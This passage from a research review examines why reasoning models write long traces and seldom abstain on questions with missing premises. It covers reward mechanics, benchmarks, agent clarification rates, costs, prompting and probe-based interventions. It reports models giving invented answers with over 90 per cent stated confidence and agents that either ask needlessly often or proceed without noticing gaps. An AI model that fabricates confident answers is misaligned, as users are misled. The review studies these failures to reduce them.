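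There is some evidence that it does. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked questions that a model already answered correctly in every attempt at the start of training. More thinking could not have increased the reward on these questions, yet responses grew longer during reinforcement learning, on training and test questions alike. The paper's explanation is that hard problems teach the model to use words that open new lines of reasoning, and the model then uses them everywhere. The experiment didn't include unanswerable questions, but a habit that spreads to easy problems could plausibly spread to those too.

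Responses also lengthened under supervised fine-tuning, so the effect isn't unique to outcome rewards. Outcome rewards don't always lengthen responses, either. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy improved substantially during reinforcement learning while its responses became slightly shorter.

### A rival explanation for length

Fatemi and colleagues think that length grows because of how the training algorithm handles wrong answers. Reinforcement learning updates a model by lowering a quantity called the loss. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, the loss is an average over the tokens in a response. Leaving out an error term, they show that it is proportional to

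−R / (T × (1 − λ)),

where *T* is the number of tokens, *λ* is a setting that is usually 0.95, and *R* is the reward minus the model's own estimate of that reward just before the end. For a wrong answer with a negative reward, *R* is negative and the loss is positive. If *R* is −0.5, the formula gives 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. The longer response spreads the same penalty over more tokens, so training favours it. For a correct answer the sign flips, and training favours the shorter response.

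On this account, models write more because they keep being wrong, not because it helps them answer. Fatemi and colleagues tested this on a small distilled DeepSeek model and four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a fixed reward of −0.5 for each failure. The loss fell as the responses grew longer. The test was small, but it resembles training on a missing-premise question, where every definite answer is wrong.

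The effect of rewarding only correct answers depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers of reasoning models use, samples several responses to each question and scores each one against the group average. It penalises a wrong answer only if another response in the group is right. When a question is unanswerable and abstaining earns no reward, all the responses get the same score, so GRPO doesn't push the model towards either answering or abstaining.

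### Rewarding abstention without pricing length

The two explanations imply different results when training rewards abstention but does not penalize length. If traces are long because nothing penalizes extra tokens, they should stay long. If they are long because the model repeatedly fails, they should shorten once it can succeed on unanswerable questions by abstaining.

Two studies from 2026 included such a training run as a baseline for their own methods. Gu and colleagues trained two reasoning models with GRPO on Fan and colleagues' defective and sound questions. Abstaining on a defective question or answering a sound one correctly earned 1 point, a wrong answer to either kind earned 0, and abstaining on a sound question lost a point. In the invented example above, this penalty means the model would have to be at least 62 per cent sure that a question has no answer, up from 38 per cent,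 for abstaining to have the higher expected reward.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models, also with GRPO, on a mix of about 60 per cent unanswerable and 40 per cent answerable questions. The reward depended only on whether the model correctly answered or correctly abstained. The table gives average length in tokens before and after training.

| Model | Unanswerable | Change | Answerable | Change |
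|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (Gu and colleagues) | 2,606 → 1,765 | −32% | 1,687 → 1,770 | +5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (Gu and colleagues) | 2,839 → 1,200 | −58% | 2,659 → 1,694 | −36% |
| Average of four small models (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | 1,261 → 1,170 | −7% | 1,055 → 1,068 | +1% |

The Qwen model's traces also became much shorter on answerable questions, so part of its reduction was not specific to unanswerable ones. A fairer measure is the ratio of trace length on unanswerable questions to trace length on answerable ones. This ratio fell by about a third in both of Gu and colleagues' models, from 1.54 to 1.00 in the DeepSeek model and from 1.07 to 0.71 in the Qwen model. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment, it fell by only 8 per cent, from 1.20 to 1.10.

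The first two rows are evidence against the idea that long traces on unanswerable questions come only from the lack of a length penalty. Gu and colleagues didn't penalise length, yet the excess disappeared. Abstention rose from 19 to 53 per cent in the DeepSeek model and from 21 to 64 per cent in the Qwen model, and a model that abstains has less reason to keep trying guesses. Both models still attempted at least 99 per cent of the answerable questions and lost less than 2 points of accuracy, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse.

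Fatemi and colleagues' analysis offers a possible mechanism. They show that under GRPO, a model becomes more likely to stop where a response stopped if that response scored above its group's average, and less likely if it scored below. Once abstaining earns a point, a short abstention counts as a success and trains the model to stop. Gu and colleagues similarly suspect that the model learned to associate shorter traces with successful abstention.

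Training on missing premises also affected hard problems that have answers. Gu and colleagues gave both models 450 competition problems of varying difficulty, with eight attempts at each. After the training, the Qwen model's average response fell from 44,000 to 34,800 tokens, and an automated evaluator found 40 per cent less unproductive hesitation. The model still solved about 87 per cent of the problems at least once. The DeepSeek model's responses showed 28 per cent less hesitation but were barely shorter. Some of the length of reasoning models' responses therefore seems unnecessary, and a different reward can reduce it without penalising token use.

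The third row of the table is harder to explain, because Tsvilodub and colleagues' models abstained more often after training but their traces hardly shortened. The most likely reason is that the prompt already included an instruction to stop as soon as the models found that information was missing. A similar instruction shortened the traces of Gu and colleagues' models without any training, so the prompt may have left training less to cut. Tsvilodub and colleagues also used smaller models, and their 4,096-token cap on training responses limited how much a long trace could shrink.

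Chance could also account for part of the difference, because Gu and colleagues trained each model only once. They averaged results over three rounds of testing, but this measures only the variation in a trained model's responses. Another training run might have produced a model with a different average response length. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a small reduction on unanswerable questions, but it is uncertain because their intervals before and after training overlap slightly.

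Both studies started with finished reasoning models and changed the reward, so they show what can shorten traces on unanswerable questions but not what made them long. To find the cause, researchers would need to train a non-reasoning model with an outcome reward on answerable problems only, and measure the length of its responses to matched pairs of questions throughout training. Shi and colleagues came close to this, but they reported refusals and accuracy, not length.

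### Distillation spreads the habit

Some models that overthink defective questions, such as s1.1, learned to reason by imitation. A model can therefore learn the behaviour without receiving an outcome reward itself.

Fan and colleagues showed that a model can pick up the behaviour by imitating a small number of examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the formulas with undefined letters, then tested it on GSM8K problems with and without a missing premise. Its responses became much longer on both kinds of problem, a new gap in length appeared between the two, and it abstained less often.

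The 50 examples were extreme, since DeepSeek-R1 averaged thousands of tokens per formula and hardly ever abstained. If the researchers used the same responses they had scored, 47 of the 50 examples showed a model reasoning at length about a question with no answer and then answering it. It isn't surprising that the student model did the same. The experiment also had no comparison group trained on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to sound questions, so it can't separate the effect of learning from long traces in general from that of learning from bad responses to defective questions.

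The result shows how the behaviour spreads from one model to another, but not how DeepSeek-R1 acquired it. Fan and colleagues guess that developers placed too few limits on length during reinforcement learning, and that models learned to produce excessive reasoning in pursuit of correct answers. They didn't test this by training models with and without such limits. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that length limits aren't necessary to remove the excess on unanswerable questions, but the lack of them could still have helped to create it.

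### Conflict with a first guess

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on what happens while a model is answering. It argues that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess when it reads a question, before it starts reasoning. If its reasoning then leads to a different answer, it tends to go back over the problem repeatedly.

Two interventions support this. Removing the question from the model's input at a later stage reduced redundant reasoning, and planting a guess changed the amount of overthinking accordingly. The researchers also found that the model's excessive attention to the question was a key part of the process, which fits the earlier traces in which models repeatedly reread the question.

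A missing premise might create a severe form of this conflict. The wording of the sprint problem suggests an ordinary answer of a few hundred metres, but the model's reasoning can never confirm one. This is conjecture, because Dang and colleagues studied overthinking on reasoning tasks in general. It is also compatible with the reward argument, since training on problems that always have answers could make a model expect one.

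### Ill-posed questions with a single answer key

The guessing argument depends on *p* being above 0, and *p* is 0 for a question with no right answer. But an ill-posed question can still have an official answer in a dataset. A model can then sometimes get credit by guessing which meaning the dataset's creators had in mind, but it gets none for asking for clarification.

Such questions seem to be common. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, February 2026) examined four widely used sets of factual questions. A language model used as a classifier labelled between 16 and 53 per cent of the questions in each set as underspecified. The question in the title is a real example. It doesn't specify which championship, which year or what "richest" means, but the dataset lists one correct answer, Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City and was marked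 wrong.

These percentages are rough, because the classifier was right only about 74 per cent of the time on questions with known labels. With that error rate, it could label 16 per cent of a dataset as underspecified even if nearly all the questions were clear. Classifier error is less likely to explain the higher figures. When the researchers had another model rewrite the flagged questions to make them specific, GPT-4o's score on one dataset rose from 35 to 52 per cent. The rewriting model was given the official answers, however, so this is the most that clearer wording could achieve.

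The four datasets are tests, and developers don't necessarily use them for reinforcement learning. If training sets contain similar questions, an outcome reward would directly encourage models to fill in missing details without saying so. The mathematics problems common in this kind of training are probably better specified than questions about football clubs, so the effect may be larger for factual questions than for the missing-premise problems that make up most of the evidence.

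## Does it happen outside mathematics and in the models of 2026?

AI models, including those released in 2026, also fail to abstain on unanswerable questions outside mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" on fewer than one in ten of the medical questions for which that was the right answer. It is much less certain that the newest models also write longer reasoning traces on such questions, because most tests outside mathematics record a model's answer but not how much it writes.

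### New tests of older models

Tests published in 2026 don't always use models from that year. In May 2026, Gu and colleagues found that several open and closed models answered most solvable questions correctly but abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of underspecified ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had the lowest score, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking both date from 2025.

Even the best model in the comparison answered more than half of the questions it should have declined. But each score averages several subjects, so the range of scores doesn't show how models do in any one subject.

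### A medical exam with a fictional organ

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four ordinary options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The last option is correct for 162 questions, including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist. They ran the model once with medium reasoning, its default setting, and once with reasoning turned off, and didn't warn it that some questions had no answer.

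| Choice on the 162 unanswerable questions | Medium reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four ordinary options | 118 | 92 |
| "None of the above" | 30 | 63 |
| "I don't know or cannot answer" | 14 | 7 |

In the last row, the abstention rate was twice as high with reasoning (8.6 per cent) as without it (4.3 per cent), but the difference is only seven questions and the two intervals overlap.

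The other rows show the opposite. GPT-6 Sol rejected all four ordinary options on 70 questions without reasoning, but on only 44 with it. "None of the above" is a sensible reply to a question about an organ that doesn't exist, although it isn't the official answer. The gap is probably too large to be chance, and a general reluctance to choose ordinary options explains little of it. On the 1,096 questions with an ordinary correct answer, the model wrongly chose one of the last two options 33 times without reasoning and 25 times with it. So reasoning seems to have made GPT-6 Sol more willing to give a definite answer where none exists, as in the matched pairs from 2025. The researchers ran each setting only once and describe their findings as preliminary.

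With medium reasoning, GPT-6 Sol made 237 mistakes on the exam. Of these, 148 (62 per cent) were on unanswerable questions, which make up 12 per cent of the exam. It answered 94.6 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly. Its stated confidence would not have alerted a user to most of the mistakes, because in 180 of the 237 it gave its chosen option a probability of at least 90 per cent.

The abstention rate is low partly because the prompt did not warn that some questions might have no answer. In earlier research with the same questions, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" 3.7 per cent of the time with a plain prompt and 44 to 52 per cent with such a warning.

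Jev, the study's main subject, is a model from TypeSafe AI that writes no text. It reads a question and assigns a probability to each option in a single step. It chose "I don't know" on 17 of the 162 questions, about as often as GPT-6 Sol. Its failure to abstain, like that of the non-reasoning models in earlier tests, occurred without a reasoning trace.

GPT-6 Sol also often gave a definite answer when experts considered the evidence inconclusive. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave it 500 research questions, each with a medical paper's abstract from which they had removed the conclusions, and asked for "yes", "no" or "maybe". When experts had judged the answer to be "maybe", the model agreed only about a quarter of the time.

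### Nonsense questions

Some questions can't be answered because they make no sense, such as how the weight of the font on an invoice affects EBITDA, a measure of company profit. *BullshitBench v2*, by the GitHub user petergpt, has 100 questions of this kind and grades whether a model clearly challenges the question, partly challenges it or goes along with it. In May 2026 the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly challenged 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted the other 27.

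More reasoning doesn't reliably help here either. Arena, which runs a public site for comparing AI models, found that reasoning lowered the rate of clear challenges for several model families. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that GPT-5.4 clearly challenged 42 per cent of the questions with maximum reasoning and 48 per cent with reasoning off. With so few questions, chance could explain a gap that small.

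Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a blog post that criticises the benchmark of the same name, compares 25 pairs of results, each from one model at two levels of reasoning. More reasoning helped in eight pairs, mostly models from Anthropic and the Qwen and Grok families. The effect varies by developer, as it did when models judged pictures of robots at work. The post also objects to the label "accepted nonsense" because some answers given this label recognised that the question was absurd and treated it as a metaphor. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how often models are fooled, and it is weaker evidence than the medical exam, which has an answer key.

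### Research agents rarely ask

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) examines what such agents do when a request leaves out details.

To find out what people leave out of their queries, the team collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers, who rewrote a query whenever they were unhappy with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. The most common omission was the scope of the question, such as a place or period, followed by technical terms and then preferences about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. These were GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained for this kind of work,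 DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch.

The table shows what the agents did with the 499 queries from the largest benchmark after the researchers removed all such details.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

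On the other two benchmarks, no agent asked more than 13 per cent of the time. The agents noticed the omission most often on the benchmark with the fewest queries, although DR Tulu gave no sign of noticing it in 48 per cent of its responses there.

A judge model scored each report by how well it met the needs in the complete query. On the largest benchmark, removing the details lowered the average score by 60 to 65 per cent, depending on the agent. The citations were about as accurate as before, but the reports answered a different question. For example, one complete query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

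This is a milder failure than inventing the length of James's sprints. A question about the benefits of a drug for bleeding has a reasonable general answer, and an agent that gives it hasn't made anything up. The percentages in the table therefore aren't comparable with abstention rates on mathematics problems, but they do show that agents seldom check what the user wants before starting a long and expensive task.

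In three of the four conditions in the same experiment, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that showed no sign of noticing the omission. The researchers suggest that agents may recognise an omission mainly when the user's intention is hard to guess, so the assumption itself may do no harm. Reports also earned no credit for making the assumption visible.

### Agents that ask too much

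In *LHAW* (February 2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, found the opposite error in some models. They took long tasks that agents could already handle, removed one or two details and ran the altered versions. They discarded any version that had become a different but valid task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes a clear request for all users if the ages are missing.

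This left 285 altered tasks in three areas: general tool use, office work in a simulated software company, and code repair. In some tasks, agents always failed without the missing detail, while in others, which Pu and colleagues call benign, they could reliably work it out for themselves. Agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details. The table gives the share of attempts in which an agent asked at least one question.

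| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 per cent of its attempts at the 100 tool-use tasks, whether or not it needed to. Twenty of the tasks were benign, and even if GPT-5.2 asked in every attempt at the other 80, it must have asked in at least about 85 per cent of its attempts at the benign ones. Among attempts that contained questions, a judge model found excessive questions in 38 per cent of GPT-5.2's, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the other models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate of asking too little, at 31 per cent.

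The questions did help GPT-5.2. Pu and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On code repair, GPT-5.2 solved 69 per cent of the altered tasks without access to the user and 91 per cent with it. On tool use, it improved from 42 to 74 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 improved almost as much on tool use, from 47 to 78 per cent, while asking fewer questions, so many of GPT-5.2's questions probably added nothing.

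GPT-5.2 asked the user questions far more often in Pu and colleagues' study than GPT-5.4 did in the study of research agents, but this is probably weak evidence of a difference between the two models. Pu and colleagues gave their agents a tool for asking the user, while the research agents had only tools for searching and reading. A model with an explicit way to ask is much more likely to do so.

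How a detail goes missing also matters. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can mislead an agent more than deleting the detail entirely, because the agent confidently picks a file when an obvious gap might have led it to ask. Obvious gaps, like the missing distance in a sprint problem, may therefore be easier to handle.

### Does the extra length carry over?

There is little evidence on how long models reason about such questions outside school mathematics. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models wrote up to 70 times more tokens than necessary. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the reasoning models it tested, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are from early 2025. Unanswerable questions are also only one of the benchmark's categories. Others test whether a model follows instructions or ignores redundant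 detail, so the 70-fold maximum doesn't measure the effect of a missing fact.

The increases of 7 to 54 per cent measured in 2026 come from mostly small open models tested on a mix of mathematics and other subjects. The excess therefore seems modest on such a mix, but these results don't show whether it disappears in any particular subject.

On the medical exam, the newer GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning used 132,100 reasoning tokens over the 1,373 questions, an average of 96. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho don't report token use separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, so the model may have used far more tokens per question on the unanswerable ones. But even if it had used all of its reasoning tokens on the 162 unanswerable questions, the average would be only 815. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on grade-school problems with a missing number. So on this exam GPT-6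 Sol gave many unsupported answers without the very long reasoning traces of the earlier models. Harder questions or a higher reasoning setting could still produce long traces.

### What the extra text costs

Developers usually charge for reasoning tokens as output, even when the user never sees them. In late September 2026, the list price of GPT-6 Sol was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. To estimate the cost, suppose a service pays these prices and receives a million questions a day, 5 per cent of which lack a necessary fact. The number of questions and the 5 per cent are invented, but the response lengths in the table come from Fan and colleagues and from Gu and colleagues.

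| Model whose response lengths are used | Tokens per unanswerable question | Daily cost of the excess over an answerable question | Daily cost of the excess over a short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025 test) | 3,246 | $1,010 | $1,520 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (2026 test) | 2,839 | $90 | $1,320 |

DeepSeek-R1 writes 2,020 more tokens on a defective question than on a sound one, which costs about 2 cents. For 50,000 questions a day, that comes to $1,010 daily, or roughly $370,000 a year. The last column instead compares the two reasoning models with GPT-4o, which averaged 202 tokens on the defective grade-school problems. That is enough to explain what is missing and ask for it, so almost everything the reasoning models wrote beyond that length was wasted.

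The Qwen model wrote only 7 per cent more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but it wasted nearly as much on them as DeepSeek-R1 did.

GPT-6 Sol's short traces on the medical exam were much cheaper. Medium reasoning raised the cost of 1,000 questions from $1.26 to $2.28 and the median wait from 1.5 to 2.3 seconds. At 100 tokens a second, an extra 2,020 tokens would add about 20 seconds to the wait. *Inducing Overthink*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that deliberately flawed questions increased the output of reasoning models by up to 26.1 times on the MATH benchmark.

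With agents, the larger loss is often a person's time. A user who receives a long report on the wrong question has to read it, work out what went wrong and pay for a second attempt. Asking first avoids this but interrupts the user, and the agent may have to wait for a reply. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was very busy, the model asked 124 questions instead of 186 over 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks. It also completed less of the work, reaching an average of 56 per cent of the checkpoints instead of 63 per cent. Pu and colleagues did not estimate the value of the user's time, so their results can't show whether asking 62 fewer questions justified the lost progress.

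## Can prompts and stopping rules fix it without retraining?

Prompts and stopping rules can fix much of the problem without retraining. In May 2026, one added instruction raised the abstention rates of two reasoning models from about 20 per cent to 53 and 66 per cent, and shortened their responses to unanswerable questions by roughly 70 per cent. But both models still answered more than a third of the questions they should have declined. Stopping rules also save tokens, but when they only cut the reasoning short, some traces that would have run on endlessly end in invented answers instead.

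### An instruction to check first

Gu and colleagues told each model to check that it had all the necessary information before reasoning. The model had to say if anything was missing or ambiguous, and otherwise answer in as few tokens as possible. The table compares the same models with and without this instruction.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
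| Abstained, unanswerable questions | 18.6% → 52.7% | 21.1% → 65.8% |
| Tokens, unanswerable questions | 2,606 → 715 | 2,839 → 960 |
| Correct, answerable questions | 91.8% → 89.1% | 97.5% → 94.0% |
| Tokens, answerable questions | 1,687 → 1,047 | 2,659 → 1,440 |

The instruction worked about as well for abstention as the same team's reinforcement learning with a simple reward for abstaining, which reached 53 and 64 per cent.

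The instruction mainly changed what the models did after they noticed a flaw. Out of 1,000 unanswerable questions, the DeepSeek model noticed the flaw but answered anyway on 267 without the instruction and 38 with it. The number of questions where it never noticed the flaw fell much less, from 547 to 435. For the Qwen model, the number where it noticed the flaw but answered anyway fell from 318 to 70, and the number where it never noticed fell from 471 to 272.

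The loss of about 3 points of accuracy on answerable questions matters because most questions have answers. Suppose that 5 per cent of a service's questions are unanswerable, the hypothetical share used in the earlier cost estimate. Out of 1,000 questions, the DeepSeek model would then decline 17 more of the 50 unanswerable ones but get about 26 fewer of the other 950 right. For both models, the gain exceeds the loss only if at least 7 to 9 per cent of questions are unanswerable, depending on whether the published accuracy counts a declined answerable question as an error. This calculation treats an invented answer and a lost correct answer as equally bad, which is wrong for a question about a drug dose. The loss may come from the demand for brevity rather than the check, but Gu and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

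### Does a prompt supply a missing ability?

Kirichenko and colleagues tried a similar remedy on *AbstentionBench*. They used a system prompt (text a developer places before the user's question) that described when a model should not answer. Both reasoning and non-reasoning models abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were justified did not fall significantly.

The researchers still consider the prompt a practical aid that doesn't address the real problem, which they describe as a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. They didn't test this directly. The results from Gu and colleagues partly support it, since the two models still missed the flaw in 27 and 44 per cent of the unanswerable questions even when told to look for one. But the same instruction raised the detection rate by 11 points in one model and 20 in the other, so the models had some unused ability.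 "Inability" seems too strong for short mathematics problems, where models often write at once that something may be wrong and their hidden states contain a signal that the question is flawed. It may be accurate for questions where the gap is harder to see.

### Where prompts fall short

The small models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested in September 2026 often failed despite a warning in their prompt. The odds of a correct abstention were about 2.8 times higher for people in the same study than for the reasoning models. The researchers report that other wordings gave broadly similar results. They didn't publish a comparison without a warning, so we can't tell from their figures how much the warning helped.

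Liu and colleagues also warned all their models. With the warning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which Gu and colleagues also tested, abstained on 50 per cent of the simple word problems in UMWP but only 37 per cent of the competition-style problems in SUM. A warning seems to help less when the flaw is harder to find.

Some wording makes traces longer. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' models with 4 billion parameters, the prompt described earlier that stressed the task's importance added 293 tokens on unanswerable questions (interval 157 to 437) and 160 on answerable ones (107 to 216). The intervals overlap, so the increase may not have been larger on unanswerable questions. A user who asks a model to think hard about a question with a missing fact will probably get a longer trace.

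### Why a token cap does not produce an abstention

A developer can also limit the length of the trace. This always limits computation, but the effect on the answer depends on what happens after the cutoff. If the program simply stops, the user gets no answer, as with the unfinished SUM traces described earlier.

The alternative is to cut the trace and make the model answer immediately, usually by adding a heading such as "Final Answer". The answer then depends on where the cut falls. In the invented trace about James's sprints, a cut just after "the length of a sprint isn't given" might lead to "I don't know", while a cut after "maybe a standard sprint is 100 metres?" would probably lead to 900. The cap depends only on the number of tokens, not on whether the question has an answer.

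A cap also affects hard questions that have answers. Liu and colleagues' models averaged about 4,400 tokens on unanswerable SUM problems and 3,500 on answerable ones, so a cap low enough to shorten most responses to the unanswerable problems would cut off many responses to the answerable ones. In Kirichenko and colleagues' earlier tests of s1.1, a tighter limit lowered accuracy and didn't reliably raise abstention.

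Early-exit rules replace the fixed limit with a test of whether the model has settled on an answer. Liu and colleagues used two as baselines, pausing the model at each "wait" to ask for its current answer. Dynasor-CoT ends the trace when the model gives the same answer three times in a row. DEER ends it when the model's confidence in its answer, calculated from the answer's token probabilities, exceeds 0.95. Both rules were designed for questions that have answers. On an unanswerable question, either rule will end the trace on a steady guess of 900 metres as readily as on a steady "I don't know".

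### Monitoring the model and interrupting it

Liu and colleagues' method looks for signs that the question is unanswerable, rather than signs that the model has settled on an answer. They published it in August 2025, and it later appeared at the AAAI 2026 conference.

1. Before use, the researchers train a probe, the simple classifier described earlier that reads a model's hidden states, on answerable and unanswerable SUM problems.
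2. While the model reasons, the program pauses at breaks such as "wait" and averages the probe's estimates over all the tokens so far. The average is an estimated probability that the question is unanswerable.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the model carries on. The threshold is 0.6 for SUM and 0.5 for UMWP.
4. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the program inserts an instruction into the trace. The text warns that the question may lack information, forbids unstated assumptions, and tells the model to stop and answer "I don't know" if any part of its reasoning depends on a missing value.
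5. An early exit then keeps the model from going back to long reasoning.

For example, suppose the probe's estimates average 0.45 over the first 200 tokens of a trace about James and 0.75 over the next 300. The overall average is (200 × 0.45 + 300 × 0.75) / 500 = 0.63, which is above 0.6, so the program intervenes.

The inserted text doesn't force the model to abstain, so the model can still answer a sound problem that the probe has wrongly flagged. This is probably why false alarms do little damage. But on unanswerable questions from SUM, the DeepSeek distillation of Qwen 7B answered "I don't know" 25 per cent of the time when asked for an answer just before the text was inserted, and 81 per cent of the time when asked just after.

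### Results on SUM and UMWP

The table averages the published results for the same five models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. SUM has 284 questions of each kind and UMWP has 300. "Correct reason" is the share of all unanswerable questions for which the model also explained the flaw correctly, as judged by another language model.

| Test set and method | Abstained | Correct reason | Tokens, unanswerable | Correct, answerable | Tokens, answerable |
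|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM, warning only | 35% | 31% | 4,382 | 66% | 3,460 |
| SUM, DEER | 44% | 38% | 3,031 | 64% | 2,271 |
| SUM, Dynasor-CoT | 55% | 47% | 2,132 | 62% | 2,155 |
| SUM, Liu and colleagues | 73% | 62% | 2,502 | 65% | 3,219 |
| UMWP, warning only | 58% | 53% | 1,498 | 89% | 758 |
| UMWP, DEER | 60% | 54% | 896 | 89% | 536 |
| UMWP, Dynasor-CoT | 64% | 56% | 743 | 87% | 566 |
| UMWP, Liu and colleagues | 74% | 65% | 1,009 | 89% | 726 |

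Liu and colleagues' method doubled the average abstention rate on SUM and lost little accuracy on answerable questions. Dynasor-CoT used the fewest tokens on unanswerable questions. On answerable ones, both early-exit rules saved more tokens than Liu and colleagues' method, which hardly shortened the traces. A developer who mainly wants to reduce cost might therefore prefer Dynasor-CoT, despite its larger loss of accuracy on SUM.

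Most of the additional abstentions were for correct reasons. On SUM, the abstention rate rose by 37 points and the share of correct reasons by 31. In the rest, the model may have followed the instruction without identifying the flaw.

The gains vary by model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved only from 50 to 60 per cent on UMWP, and its traces became slightly longer. The probe had an advantage on SUM because it was trained on questions from the same dataset. The researchers used a different threshold for each dataset and don't explain how they chose each one, so performance on a new kind of question could be lower.

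### Stopping and instructing do different jobs

Liu and colleagues then removed the inserted instruction and the early exit one at a time. These are the results for the DeepSeek distillation of Qwen 7B on the unanswerable SUM questions.

| Version | Abstained | Invented an answer | No answer within 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Early exit without the instruction | 43.5% | 35.2% | 21.3% |
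| Instruction without early exit | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% |
| Both | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% |

Early exit alone reduced the share of unfinished traces by 33 points. Abstentions rose by 22 points and invented answers by 10, so about a third of the traces it ended seem to have become invented answers. On SUM, invented answers increased in all five models, by 6 to 14 points. Early exit used the probe to choose when to stop, so a plain cap, which has no signal that a question is flawed, would probably do worse.

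The instruction alone reduced both kinds of failure. In Qwen3-8B, it produced an abstention rate of 73.6 per cent, almost as high as the full method's 75.3 per cent.

The method needs access to the model's hidden states, so customers using a commercial model over the internet can't apply it. The researchers also tested triggers that use only the model's written answers. The simplest intervenes as soon as the model answers "I don't know" at a pause. With Qwen3-8B on UMWP, it produced more abstentions than the probe (91 per cent against 87) but lower accuracy on answerable questions (90 per cent against 94). On SUM, the probe did better with every model, scoring 74 per cent against 42 with the Qwen 7B distillation.

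Liu and colleagues didn't test the strict inserted text at the start of the prompt. The warning they put there was milder, so part of the gain may come from the stronger wording rather than the timing. If so, customers without access to a model's hidden states could get some of the benefit by using stricter wording in their prompts.

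## Can training teach a model to stop and abstain?

Training can teach a model to stop and abstain, but it also reduces the number of correct answers. In May 2026, Gu and colleagues trained two reasoning models to decide whether a question has an answer before trying to solve it. The models then abstained on 88.5 and 72.4 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from about 20 per cent, and their responses to these questions shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. But they also began to decline some answerable questions and got more of the remaining ones wrong. Three other methods from 2026 use different rewards, and the loss of correct answers varies among them.

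### How GRPO scores a group of responses

Two of the four methods use GRPO, the algorithm that compares each response with others to the same question. Gu and colleagues used groups of eight. A judge model or a program gives each response a reward *r*. The algorithm then calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the group's rewards and gives each response an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

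Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update stops the probabilities from changing too much at once.

Suppose a question lacks a fact needed to answer it, abstaining gets 1 point and answering gets 0, and two of the eight responses abstain. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of about +1.7 and each answer about −0.6. If none of the eight abstains, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that never abstains therefore can't learn to do so from the reward alone, and it helps to train the model on examples of abstaining first.

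### A verdict before any solving

In Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model must begin its reasoning with a short block that lists what the question provides, checks whether anything is missing, and ends with a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". In one of their examples, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices herself, and the question is how many slices remain. In the block, the model notes that the number of slices in the whole pizza is missing, so the two slices can't be compared with the fractions. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and explain to the user what is missing. Otherwise, it solves the problem as usual.

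The researchers first trained the models on 1,091 examples in this format. GPT-5.2 wrote the examples, given whether each question was answerable and, if so, the correct answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a four-term reward.

| Term | What earns it |
|---|---|
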